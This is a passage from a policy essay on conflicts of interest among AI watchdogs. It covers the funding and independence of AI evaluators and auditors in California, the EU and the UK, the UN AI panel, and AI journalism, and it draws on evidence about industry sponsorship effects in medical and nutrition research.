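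Earlier drafts would have let the state charge evaluators fees to cover its costs, according to the version history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). One draft would also have given developers of certified models a legal presumption that they had taken reasonable care. Legislators dropped both provisions, and the final law makes an audit relevant but not conclusive evidence in a lawsuit. Dropping the presumption was wise, because the presumption would have given labs a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier, but its removal also left them with little reason to seek an assessment at all.

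The companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of auditors. According to CalMatters' summary of the bill, it bars auditors from negotiating for a job with a company while auditing it, and from auditing a company if a financial or other tie would reasonably seem to impair their judgment. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that she saw the two laws as a first step towards a system with more required audits.

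OpenAI said on the day of the signing that it would prefer Congress to require independent assessments nationally. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would do so. According to the Assembly committee, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Commerce Department, would license auditors and set their conflict-of-interest rules, and large developers would hire one twice a year. Licensing improves on Illinois's approach because the center could suspend a lax auditor, but developers would still choose their own auditors from the licensed list. Anthropic's June 2026 proposal goes further by asking governments to fund evaluators directly or arrange pooled money so that no evaluator depends on one developer.

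### Europe's power to send its own experts

Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself through its AI Office, or appoint independent experts to do so, rather than rely on an auditor the lab picked. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine the model's developer up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with OpenAI's revenue, 3% would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times Illinois's maximum penalty for a first violation.

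In March 2026 the Commission published draft rules on how these evaluations would work. Uuk (2026), in *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on Evaluations and Enforcement Proceedings*, welcomed the access the rules would give evaluators. They could examine a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) and the machines it runs on, and could have any access that the company gives its own employees. The Commission could also make the company switch off logging that would let the company watch the tests. A company that knew exactly what evaluators were testing could adjust the model before they finished.

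The draft was weaker on the experts' independence. It covered ties through ownership, management, staff and contracts over the previous 12 months, but the Commission only had to take these "into account", and experts did not have to declare their interests. The European Medicines Agency does not let people sit on its committees if they worked for a drug company in the past three years. The European Food Safety Authority asks experts to declare investments, research funding and advisory roles from the past five years. Both agencies publish their experts' declarations. Under the Commission's draft, an expert whose laboratory ran on free credits from OpenAI might not have had to report them.

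Uuk, who works for the Future of Life Institute, proposed a modified version of the drug agency's rules. He would let experts come straight from AI companies until August 2028, provided they had cut their current ties, because so few others have the skills. After that, a conflict with any developer in the previous year would exclude them. Experts would also have to wait 12 months after an evaluation before working for a developer. This is a sensible compromise, and the waiting period after the evaluation is the most valuable part, because a past employer can't reward an evaluator for a lenient report unless it hires them again.

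The draft also had no provision on publishing results. Without a duty to publish, the Commission could run an excellent evaluation and the public would learn only whether it led to a fine.

### Three evaluators paid from taxes

The AI Act as passed has no equivalent of the Digital Services Act's fee, and the EU pays the Act's experts from its general budget. Britain and the United States also fund their main public evaluators from taxes.

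| Public evaluator | Budget | Staff | Legal power over labs | What it gets from companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | £66 million a year | More than 100 technical staff | None to demand a model | Access by agreement; contributions to a research fund |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Up to $10 million set aside by Congress in fiscal 2026 | Dozens, by outside estimates | None of its own | Access by agreement |
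| EU AI Office | Part of the EU budget, with a contract of about €9 million for outside technical help | More than 125 in 2025, many on work other than testing | Can demand information and access, and the Commission can fine | Access by law |

The British institute is the strongest at testing, but it cannot require labs to take part. It sees models before release because the labs agree to show them. A lab that stopped co-operating would break no law, though it would offend a government, which is a greater deterrent than offending a nonprofit. British taxpayers fund the institute, so it does not need the labs' money, but the labs still control its access to their models. The EU AI Office has strong powers but fewer people who can use them, and it buys advice from evaluators such as METR.

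The British institute also receives some company money. Anthropic, OpenAI and Amazon's cloud business have supported its Alignment Project, which funds alignment research by outside scientists. The contributions don't pay for the institute's tests of those companies' models, but they are still hard to justify. A government that can find £66 million a year for the institute could pay for the research as well, so that the institute would not be indebted to the companies it tests.

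Public evaluators also co-operate across borders through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include Britain, the United States and the EU. Its guide for outside evaluators, *Best Practice*, covers how to choose tests, run them and bring out a model's full abilities. Small evaluators that can't afford to develop their own methods can use these for free. The guide covers only automated tests, and it leaves attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents and the interpretation of results to other work.

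### Political direction, budget cuts and pay

The network used to be called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The British institute changed "Safety" to "Security" in its own name in February 2025, and in June the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Ministers changed the names, and the work changed too. In March 2025 Wired reported that new instructions to the American institute's research partners had dropped "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and added a request to reduce "ideological bias". The administration could do this without changing the institute's budget.

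Opponents of public evaluation can also point to June 2026, when an 18-day export-control order from the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to disable two of its models worldwide. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, criticised the order as a use of executive discretion with no statutory process. The same department houses the center that tests models. Labs and the public therefore have some reason to worry that test results could feed a similar decision, and that a lab on better terms with the department would escape it.

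Governments also have commercial interests in AI. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which houses the AI Security Institute, has signed agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind to bring their technology into public services and attract investment. The usual remedy is to move the evaluator out of the department that wants the investment and give its head a fixed term. Having more than one government test the same model also helps, since a British minister can't easily suppress a result that the EU also has.

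The threat of cuts is real, but some watchdogs are more exposed than others. A minister can reduce an ordinary budget in any year, and the American center has no statute of its own to protect it. Fees give some protection. During the 43-day shutdown of the US government in late 2025, the FDA went on reviewing drugs with fees it had already collected, although it couldn't accept new applications that required one. The law on drug fees also lets the FDA collect them only if Congress keeps the agency's tax funding above a set level, so legislators can't replace that funding with the industry's money.

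Fees do not protect an agency from politicians who want it gone. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the PCAOB and give its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission. The plan failed because the Senate's parliamentarian ruled that it didn't belong in a budget bill. The Commission then approved a 2026 budget for the board of about $362 million, roughly 9% less than the year before, even though no listed company had withheld any of its fees.

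Pay is the most practical objection. The UK AI Security Institute has advertised technical jobs at up to about £145,000, which is high for the civil service. METR's recent advertisement for a forensics specialist started at more than $400,000, and the labs offer shares on top of large salaries. Some people accept less to do public work, and the institute has hired well, but an evaluator that relies on people giving up more than half their income will keep losing them.

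A levy can pay for higher salaries if the law puts the evaluator outside the civil service. Congress set up the PCAOB as a nonprofit corporation partly for this reason, and its chair used to earn more than $670,000, several times a senior federal official's salary. Such high pay is easy to attack, and the Securities and Exchange Commission cut the chair's salary by about half for 2026. A lower pay ceiling, covering both board members and the engineers an AI evaluator is short of, would be easier to defend.

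### Officials' own ties and the UN's AI panel

Publicly funded evaluators can still have staff with ties to AI companies. Geoffrey Irving, the British institute's chief scientist, worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Paul Christiano, whose links to METR have drawn criticism, ran safety work at the American institute after leaving OpenAI.

The sharpest dispute over such ties concerns the United Nations' Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which assesses evidence about AI for governments. The UN's *Panel Members* lists 40 people from universities, companies, civil society and government. The co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist who won the Turing Award, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel doesn't test models, but its reports shape what governments believe about them.

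The UN's AI panel began without settled rules. Governments couldn't agree on detailed principles, so they adopted a vague resolution, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. By contrast, a plenary of member states decides the rules on conflicts of interest for each of the UN's climate and biodiversity panels.

When the AI panel published its preliminary report in July 2026, it listed its funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, whose money comes from a technology fortune. Tucker and colleagues objected that the panel did not disclose the amounts or conditions of the funding and published no declarations of members' interests. They added that this was not evidence of capture. They also disclosed their own ties. Dignum had sat on the UN body that recommended creating the panel, and the site that published the article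 has taken Omidyar money.

On 25 September, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest* (Ahmed, 2026), an article in the British news outlet Byline Times, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed, including OpenAI and Anthropic. According to the article, the UN responded by acknowledging "conflicts" of interest. The admission matters because the panel has "Independent" in its name, but it doesn't establish that any donor changed a finding.

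Some ties of this kind were already public. LawZero, the AI safety nonprofit that Bengio helps to lead, started in 2025 with money from Jaan Tallinn, Schmidt Sciences and Open Philanthropy, which is now Coefficient Giving. Tallinn, Eric Schmidt and Coefficient's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, were all early investors in Anthropic. The more plausible worry is about the panel's choice of subjects, since Bengio is among the labs' best-known critics and seems unlikely to protect them. Tucker and colleagues noticed that the panel's report gave most space to frontier AI and catastrophic risk and much less to the harms of systems already in use, and that this matched the research interests of some of the panel's most prominent members. Donors who care about catastrophic risk have funded the same research for years. The emphasis may be right, but the panel didn't explain it.

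Tucker and colleagues propose published declarations of interests, a standing committee that can exclude members from decisions in which they have an interest, and pooled contributions instead of earmarked national donations. They also want a firewall between the scientists and the UN office that serves as their secretariat, because that office has policy aims of its own. The declarations should come first, since they cost almost nothing and the European Medicines Agency already publishes its experts' declarations in a searchable database.

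The UN could go further and stop taking donations for the panel. It could instead fund the panel from its existing levy, the assessed contributions that every member state owes under a formula based largely on national income. The panel's costs would be a tiny part of that budget, and no foundation or single government could claim to have paid for it. The contributions are legally compulsory, but the United States, which owes the largest share, has often paid late.

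## How AI journalism is funded and what protects it

Journalists can investigate an AI lab without its permission, while evaluators who lack access to the lab can test only the products it sells. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper of the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Testing OpenAI's models would not have revealed this, and the company was unlikely to hire an auditor to look into it. Within a week of the report, OpenAI said it would drop the practice.

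Labs can still make such reporting difficult. Piper needed former employees who would talk, and the agreements she exposed existed to keep them quiet. If a reporter found out that Halden had given its evaluator the weaker model, Halden couldn't stop her from publishing, but it could leave her out of the briefing on its next release so that her competitors got the story first. She also needs an employer that can pay her and will defend her if Halden sues, and some of that employer's revenue may come from AI companies. Twelve days after Piper's first story, Vox's parent company announced a licensing deal with OpenAI.

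### How AI money reaches newsrooms

The largest sums come from licensing deals, in which an AI company pays to train on a publisher's articles or to use them in a chatbot's answers. Rob Kelly, who tracks these deals, had logged 99 by September 2026, according to The Media Copilot's *What 99 AI licensing deals reveal about the future of publishing* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that its parent company, News Corp, could receive more than $250 million from OpenAI over five years, partly in credits for OpenAI's software. The Journal also reported that Amazon pays the New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year, which is nearly 1% of the Times's 2024 revenue. Because the articles already exist, almost all of that money is profit, and it equals about 6% or 7% of the company's 2024 operating profit.

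More deals followed in November 2026. Anthropic paid a news publisher for the first time, signing with the Associated Press, whose stories run in many newspapers (Ehsan, 2026, *Anthropic Just Paid a News Publisher for the First Time*). Condé Nast signed a multi-year deal with Meta (Davies, 2026, *Condé Nast strikes AI licensing deal with Meta*). Most publishers have nothing comparable. Scott Purcell, an independent Australian publisher, told AdNews that News Corp's agreement was an exception (*AI licensing isn't a life raft for the publishing industry*, 2026). A publisher hoping for a deal may have as much reason to be polite to AI companies as one that already has a deal.

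Publishers that are suing AI companies have the opposite conflict, because a newspaper seeking damages from OpenAI gains if the public thinks badly of the company. The Seattle Times and Newsday sued OpenAI and Microsoft in September 2026 (*Complaint*, 2026), even though both had been among the first newspapers in a fellowship programme that the two companies funded. A lawsuit can also end in a commercial deal. *Who's suing AI and who's signing* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the Brazilian newspaper Folha settled with OpenAI this way.

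AI companies also buy advertising. OpenAI's first Super Bowl commercial reportedly cost about $14 million and aired in February 2025 on Fox, whose parent company also owns Fox News. The amount is small for a national broadcaster. A technology podcast or newsletter is more exposed to pressure from advertisers, since AI companies may be its main sponsors.

OpenAI has become the largest corporate donor to American journalism. In *How to Think About All That Funding from Open AI*, Tofel (2026) puts its cash gifts to newsrooms at $25 million over the last few years, many times what Microsoft or Google gave. Tofel used to run the business side of the investigative newsroom ProPublica and has consulted for two of the charities that distribute the money. One of them, the Lenfest Institute, runs the fellowship programme that the Seattle Times and Newsday joined. In *OpenAI adds another $10 million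 to Lenfest AI fellowships*, Abu-Fadel (2026) reported that OpenAI promised the programme another $10 million in September, half in cash and half in product credits.

These grants help newsrooms build AI tools and don't pay for reporting on OpenAI, which makes direct interference less likely. Ben Werdmuller, who took part as ProPublica's technology director, writes in *The Lenfest AI Collaborative has additional funding* (2026) that he never felt pushed to be less careful about AI. Tofel is more worried about dependence. He expects the money to stop one day, as Facebook's did, and urges newsrooms that take it to also spend more on investigating AI companies. Credits add a problem that cash doesn't, because a newsroom that builds its tools on free OpenAI software will have to pay for the software or rebuild the tools when the credits run out.

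An AI company can also buy the outlet. In April 2026 OpenAI bought TBPN, a daily online talk show about the technology business. The Financial Times put the price in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. OpenAI promised the hosts editorial independence but placed the show under Chris Lehane, who runs the company's political strategy. An owner has all five powers over a watchdog even if it promises independence, so viewers should treat the show as company media when it covers OpenAI or its rivals.

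Philanthropic fellowships are the most disputed source of funding. They pay reporters to cover AI critically, but some of the donors have a financial interest in AI. The Omidyar Network, the philanthropic organisation of eBay's founder, offers freelance journalists $50,000 for six months ($8,000 a month plus a travel budget), according to *Reporters in Residence (Winter 2026)*. The Pulitzer Center offers nine reporters up to $25,000 each. The Tarbell Center runs the most prominent fellowship programme on AI.

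### The Tarbell Center

The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism is a nonprofit that trains reporters, pays their salaries and places them in newsrooms. Its *Fellowship* page describes a three-month course followed by nine months at a host such as CBS News, Time or MIT Technology Review. Fellows earn $75,000 to $120,000, and senior fellows up to $135,000. The programme grew from seven fellows in 2024 to 16 in 2025.

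Manifund's *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, an entry in a public database of grants, records that the center has received about $26 million from 11 funders since 2022. Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic, gave $23.1 million, or 89%. Jaan Tallinn, another early Anthropic investor, gave 8%. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, gave $10,000, a small sum, but one that connects an evaluator to reporters who might write about it.

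Tarbell's firewall leaves the host newsroom's editors in charge of Tarbell fellows. Cillian Crosson, Tarbell's executive director, says it never directs coverage, assignments or angles. But Tarbell interviews candidates before the newsrooms see them, then trains the fellows for three months using its own curriculum. It says it selects for journalistic excellence, not ideology. Still, a funder that chooses and trains reporters has considerable influence even if it never sees their drafts.

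In October 2026 Tarbell also began funding whole projects. Tani (2026) reported in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism* that it plans to give newsrooms at least $10 million by the end of 2027. According to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), the first grant, $480,000, went to *Machine Gods*, an NPR video podcast by Kevin Roose and Casey Newton, and NPR is to receive another $250,000. Creative Writing News lists Newton among the journalists who judge Tarbell's smaller reporting grants. The two programmes are separate, but a funder should explain its choice when its first large grant goes to one of its own judges.

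### OpenAI's complaint to NBC News

In autumn 2025 NBC News reported that OpenAI had made legal threats against nonprofits that criticised it. Tarbell was paying the reporter. According to Tani (2025), in *AI critics funded AI coverage at top newsrooms*, OpenAI complained privately to NBC that the Future of Life Institute, one of the nonprofits in the story, helped fund Tarbell. NBC then added a note to the article disclosing the connection.

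OpenAI was right that readers should have been told that the institute, which appeared in the story as a victim, had helped to pay the reporter. But Manifund's database records only $150,000 from the institute, less than 1% of what Tarbell has received. OpenAI also objected to who had paid for the reporting, not to the reporting itself, and it declined to comment to Tani. Crosson replied that OpenAI was trying to discredit the journalism instead of addressing its findings. People familiar with NBC's arrangement said that fellows there answer to NBC's editors, but their refusal to discuss it on the record did not help NBC.

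The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, made a broader complaint in *Tech donors fund media fellowship shaping coverage of their pet issue*. It reviewed what the 2025 fellows had published and found that AI safety and regulation were among the most frequent subjects. It argued that this suited Tarbell's donors, many of whom belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that takes the risk of an AI catastrophe seriously. But the review had no comparison group, and it counted stories about cheating, deepfakes and the energy use of data centres, subjects that any AI reporter covers. A better test would compare the fellows' stories with those of colleagues on the same beat in the same newsroom.

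The Examiner's stronger point was that NBC took on its Tarbell fellow about a month before it announced large layoffs. When newsrooms are shrinking, a donor who pays for one kind of reporter changes the mix of news even if every story is fair. Other funders would change it differently. The Pulitzer Center, for instance, complains that large technology companies are "pushing inevitability and extinction narratives", and its fellows mostly investigate surveillance, government use of AI and the physical infrastructure behind it.

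By September 2026 the complaint had shifted from the donors' beliefs to their investments. A second Examiner article, by Crozier (2026), was headlined *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*. Tani had already noted, without giving figures, that some fellows' stories criticized both OpenAI and Anthropic, which counts against the idea that the money protects Anthropic.

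The New York Times faced a similar complaint in November. A day after announcing that it had hired Jasmine Sun to write about AI for its opinion section, it published her article on what Anthropic's employees believe, just as the company was setting its share price. Sun had received $50,000 as an Omidyar resident earlier in the year, and Omidyar's Anthropic shares were worth more than $55 million when trading opened. The article mentioned neither fact. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026) relayed these details in *Anthropic投资人被曝资助《纽约时报》专栏作者，关联媒体曾要求黄仁勋辞职*. Its source was ZeroHedge, an American site often hostile to mainstream newspapers, and it added that there was no direct evidence that any investor had influenced the article. Omidyar replied that its residents have full editorial autonomy. Tarbell had also funded Sun, but for an August story on data centres that disclosed the grant. The Omidyar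 residency had ended by the time Sun wrote about Anthropic, so its influence was probably slight, but the Times would have avoided the complaint if the article had included one sentence of disclosure.

### Transformer's rules for its own staff

Tarbell also publishes Transformer, a newsletter on AI policy whose main funder is Coefficient Giving. Transformer's *Editorial standards and ethics* is more specific than the Society of Professional Journalists' code, which many American newsrooms use as a starting point.

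| Matter | Transformer | Society of Professional Journalists |
|---|---|---|
| Gifts | Nothing worth more than about $50 from companies or sources; pays its own travel | Refuse gifts, favours and free travel; no amount given |
| Spouse at an AI company | Reporter can't cover that company directly, but may cover its rivals and must disclose the tie | Avoid conflicts of interest, and disclose those that are unavoidable |
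| Shares | None in individual companies it covers, and no AI funds; broad index funds allowed | No specific rule |
| Friendships | No disclosure | No specific rule |
| Funders | Disclosed when a story reports on them or interviews their staff | Give donors no favoured treatment |

Transformer's rule on spouses is stricter than the practice of some well-known journalists. Newton, for example, has continued to cover Anthropic after telling his audience that his partner works there. At Transformer he could not cover Anthropic directly, but he could cover OpenAI if he disclosed the tie, much as Transluce discloses money from a developer's competitors. Freelancers only have to tell their editor about a conflict, and the editor decides whether to tell readers.

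Reporters don't have to disclose friendships, which is odd in a field this small. A reporter may go easier on a close friend at a lab than on a company in which she owns $500 of shares. A newsletter could not list every friendship, but it could keep reporters off stories about people they are close to.

Transformer must disclose its funding when it writes about Coefficient Giving. Its rules don't require this when it writes about a company in which Coefficient's main donor has invested, although its critics are concerned about such links. After critics complained about the Guardian's funding from Omidyar, the newspaper went further and added a note that Omidyar had bought Anthropic shares, according to *The Guardian’s funding relationship with liberal group Omidyar* (2026), from the conservative site BizPac Review. The note didn't give the size of the holding.

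### What advertising does to coverage

Newsrooms nearly always say that money doesn't influence their coverage. Two studies of advertising tested this by comparing what different publications wrote about the same kinds of companies.

In *Advertising Spending and Media Bias*, Graham Beattie, Ruben Durante and two colleagues studied how newspapers cover car recalls. Readers want to know about safety recalls, but carmakers would rather they didn't. The researchers matched recalls between 2000 and 2014 with articles and car advertisements in more than 100 American newspapers. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that advertised more with them, and the gap was larger for more serious defects. Competition from other newspapers reduced the bias, while competition from online platforms for advertising increased it. They also found some evidence that less coverage led to more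 deaths on the road.

In *Do Ads Influence Editors?* (2006), Jonathan Reuter and Eric Zitzewitz examined whether advertising improved a mutual fund's chances of being recommended. They compared three personal finance magazines (Money, Kiplinger's and SmartMoney) with the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal from 1997 to 2002. They controlled for each fund's past returns, size and costs, and for how much its managers advertised elsewhere. The magazines were more likely to recommend funds whose managers had bought more advertising from them, but the researchers found no such link in the newspapers. This difference is probably because fund companies supplied much more of the magazines' advertising revenue.

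A magazine's recommendation brought a fund new money equal to roughly a tenth of its assets over the following year. But readers lost little from the advertising's influence, because the funds the magazines would have picked without it did about as well. Missing news of a serious recall is worse than buying an average fund, and missing a warning about a dangerous AI model could be worse still.

Neither study was an experiment, so something other than advertising could explain part of the pattern. Both also concern advertising, which a company can withdraw after any bad story. A licensing contract usually runs for years at an agreed price, so the pressure should be weaker for most of its term and grow as renewal approaches. News Corp's five-year deal with OpenAI, for example, runs until 2029. The findings apply best to small AI publications with a few large sponsors, which resemble the finance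 magazines. They apply least to the New York Times, where Reuter and Zitzewitz found no bias and Amazon's payments make up about 1% of the paper's revenue.

Researchers could repeat the recall study on AI, using incidents such as OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face in place of recalls. They could measure how much space publishers gave such incidents before and after signing a contract with OpenAI, and compare that with the space given by publishers that didn't sign one.

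The two studies are weaker evidence about philanthropic grants, because the carmakers wanted newspapers to ignore a subject and Tarbell's donors want them to cover one. Martin Scott, Mel Bunce and Kate Wright interviewed journalists and foundation staff for *Foundation Funding and the Boundaries of Journalism* (2019), and found that foundations did not try to dictate content. But their money encouraged journalists to produce longer pieces on the few broad subjects that foundations cared about, and to take on extra work that wasn't reporting. This fits the complaint about Tarbell's effect on the mix of news much better than the suspicion that donors edit stories.

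### What protects a newsroom

Money from many readers is the best protection, because no single subscriber can threaten a newspaper by cancelling. The recall study supports this, since newspapers that had to compete for readers were less biased. But readers have preferences too, and an outlet that depends on subscriptions from people who fear AI will be tempted to keep them frightened. Specialist AI reporting may also have too few readers to pay for it.

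An endowment, money that a newsroom invests so it can live on the income, would protect it from donors who change their minds, but it is expensive. If Coefficient's $23.1 million had gone into an endowment that paid out 4% annually, it would yield about $924,000 a year, enough for only nine fellows at $100,000 each. A newsroom with an endowment may still take other money. The Guardian's owner has an investment fund of more than £1 billion, but the Guardian has taken Omidyar's grants and signed a licensing deal with OpenAI.

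In a blind pool, an intermediary mixes money from many donors so that neither the donors nor the newsroom know whose money paid for which work. This works only if the donors give similar amounts. Coefficient gives Tarbell so much that host newsrooms would know where the money came from. Without Coefficient, Tarbell's recorded income since 2022 would be about $2.9 million. A blind pool also makes disclosure harder. NBC could not have told its viewers who funded Tarbell if it hadn't been able to find out.

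Every newsroom should insist on editorial control in its funding contracts, since adding it costs nothing. Retraction Watch's *Our Editorial Independence Policy* adopts standard wording from the Institute for Nonprofit News, which gives the newsroom full authority over its content and gives funders no right to review it. A funder can still decline to renew its support, as with evaluators. Licensing contracts could at least bar an AI company from cutting payments or ending the deal early because of coverage. *New York Times among surge of sign-ups to publisher AI coalition SPUR* (Tobitt, 2026) reports that the newspaper has joined SPUR, a coalition of publishers that wants common standards for AI licensing. SPUR could ask for this protection.

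Disclosure in each article is almost as easy. The Center for Public Integrity's *Gift Acceptance Policy* requires it whenever a story mentions a funder. Tofel adds that a newsroom should name the original source of the money as well as the charity that passed it on. For a Tarbell fellow writing about Anthropic, two sentences would be enough: "The Tarbell Center pays this reporter's salary. Its largest funder is Coefficient Giving, whose main donor was an early investor in Anthropic."

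Sometimes a newsroom has to return a donation. WNET, a public television station in New York, took $3.5 million from the Arnold Foundation for a series on public pensions, which the foundation's founder was campaigning to cut. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, WNET said less than three months after the series began that it would return the gift to remove any perception of influence. In September 2026, the Tarbell Center also returned $28,650 it had raised through Manifund, because Manifund had hired Caroline Ellison, who pleaded guilty to fraud over the collapse of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. That was about 0.1% of the money Tarbell has received, whereas Tarbell could not return Coefficient's share and keep operating.

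## Does money from an interested party change the findings?

People may suspect that money influences a watchdog's findings when a lab pays its evaluator, a donor owns Anthropic shares or a newspaper has a contract with OpenAI. If that suspicion were wrong, company payment would need few safeguards. Researchers have tested it most thoroughly in medicine, because drug companies pay for many trials of their own products and most published reports name the sponsor. They look for a funding effect, which means that sponsored studies favour the sponsor more often than other studies do.

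### Drug and device trials

The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Andreas Lundh and four colleagues for Cochrane, an international network that compiles medical evidence. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs or medical devices with studies that had other sponsors. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*.

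The review gives its results as risk ratios, which divide the rate of an outcome in one group by the rate in another. For favourable results on whether a treatment works, Cochrane found a ratio of 1.27 between sponsored and independent trials. Suppose that 100 out of 200 independent trials (50%) favour the drug they test. At that ratio, 127 out of 200 sponsored trials (63.5%) would do so. One would expect 100 of those 127 at the independent rate, but a reader can't tell which ones are the extra 27. The ratio doesn't mean that 27% of sponsored trials are wrong.

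The ratio for the studies' overall conclusions was higher, at 1.34. The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions.

The reviewers tested whether sloppy methods explained the gap by comparing the two groups on the usual measures of study quality. Sponsored studies did as well as the others at assigning patients to treatments at random, keeping track of them and reporting all the planned outcomes. They did better at blinding, which means keeping patients and doctors from knowing who gets which treatment. Differences in measured quality therefore could not explain the gap. This is a problem for AI labs, which usually defend evaluations they paid for by saying the methods were sound.

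The review has much less evidence on harms, which are what AI evaluators mostly look for. Only four papers compared how often sponsored and other studies reported favourable results on side effects. Sponsored studies did so 1.37 times as often, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from 0.64 to 2.93. Sponsorship could have made favourable results more common, made them less common or had no effect.

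A drug company might also get better results because it tests better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) dealt with this by comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other but had different funders. For example, Wyeth sold the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac, made by its rival Eli Lilly. Effexor did better in 12 of those trials, but in only one of the three that someone else paid for.

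Oostrom examined all the antidepressant and antipsychotic trials she could find, all of them randomised and double-blind, and found that a drug appeared 49% more effective when its own maker sponsored the trial. She also confirmed that companies test more effective drugs and choose weaker drugs to compare them with, but her method holds both factors constant, so neither can explain the 49%.

### Passive smoking, food and statins

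The effect can be far larger than in drug trials. In *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) examined 106 reviews of research on passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. Barnes and Bero accounted for each article's quality, topic, year and peer-review status, and found that the tobacco tie was the only factor that predicted the conclusion.

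The evidence is weaker in nutrition. *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (Chartres, Fabbri and Bero, 2016) combined eight reports covering 340 studies. Studies sponsored by food companies reached favourable conclusions 1.31 times as often as others, but the confidence interval just included 1, which would mean no difference. Two reports found no association between sponsorship and statistically significant results. Drinks may be an exception. *Does Industry Sponsorship Undermine the Integrity of Nutrition Research?* (Katan, 2007) discusses an analysis of studies on milk, juice and soft drinks. None of the 16 trials and similar experiments funded entirely by industry had an unfavourable result, compared with seven of the other 19.

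Krauth, Anglemyer and colleagues (2014), in *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies*, found that animal studies of statins, drugs that lower cholesterol, showed smaller benefits when they had industry money, the reverse of what one might expect. One explanation they offer is that modest estimates help a company at this stage, because human trials are expensive and it would like to drop a weak drug before starting them. The sample was small, with only 19 studies that had any industry money. Despite the smaller benefits, 18 of those 19 studies favoured the drug in their conclusions.

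| Studies compared | Outcome favourable to the industry | With industry ties or money | Without | Risk ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs and devices | Results on effectiveness | – | – | 1.27 (1.17–1.37) |
| Drugs and devices | Conclusions | – | – | 1.34 (1.19–1.51) |
| Reviews of passive smoking | Conclusion that it is not harmful | 29 of 31 | 10 of 75 | About 7 |
| Nutrition | Conclusions | – | – | 1.31 (0.99–1.72) |
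| Statins in animals | Results | 9 of 17 | 18 of 25 | 0.74 (0.44–1.23) |
| Statins in animals | Conclusions | 18 of 19 | 21 of 28 | 1.26 (0.99–1.60) |

Bero co-wrote all four sources in the table, so a sceptic could say the evidence comes from one school of thought. But she published the weak result and the one in the opposite direction along with the rest, and Oostrom, an economist using a different method, also found a substantial effect.

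If bias follows the sponsor's interest, it should raise some AI test scores and lower others. A lab wants high scores on tests of coding or mathematics, because they help sell the model, and low scores on tests of whether the model can help make a weapon. The lab may also be honest about flaws in its internal testing early in development, when they are easy to fix, but less honest in the report it publishes at release.

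### How money can change findings without fraud

In *Food-Industry-Backed Research Gives Results Funders Want, New Analysis Shows*, Bero told Scientific American that companies influence research through the choice of questions, study design, the interpretation of data and the decision whether to publish. Funders can also pick researchers who already agree with them, and none of these methods requires anyone to invent a result.

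**The choice of question.** *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* describes a survey of projects sponsored by food companies. About 40% dealt with lack of exercise as a cause of ill health, and 10% with highly processed food. Exercise does matter, and the studies may all have been good, but someone who read them all would get the wrong idea of what makes people fat.

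An AI lab has the same choice when it decides which dangers to pay someone to test. Halden might commission an excellent study of biological weapons, where its safeguards are strong, but no study of whether lonely users become dependent on its chatbot. Developers interviewed for *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* gave low priority to disclosures on social impact unless they helped sell the product or the law required them.

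**The choice of comparison.** Most company-funded trials in a 2006 overview compared the sponsor's drug with a placebo, with another of the sponsor's own drugs or with a different dose of the same one. A drug that beats a placebo may still be worse than what doctors already prescribe. AI evaluators also have to choose a comparison when they measure how much a model adds to what a person could do without it. The model will seem to add little if the comparison group is trained biologists with plenty of time and a good search engine, but it may seem to add a lot if the group is beginners.

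How hard the evaluator tries to get the model to succeed matters just as much. Suppose a model completes a dangerous task in 10% of attempts. The chance of seeing at least one success rises from 10% with one attempt to 65% with ten independent attempts (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and a patient criminal would probably try more than once. Better instructions, extra software tools or a version of the model without its safeguards could raise that chance further. An evaluator that is short of time or unsure of its next contract can stop testing early and still describe its method accurately.

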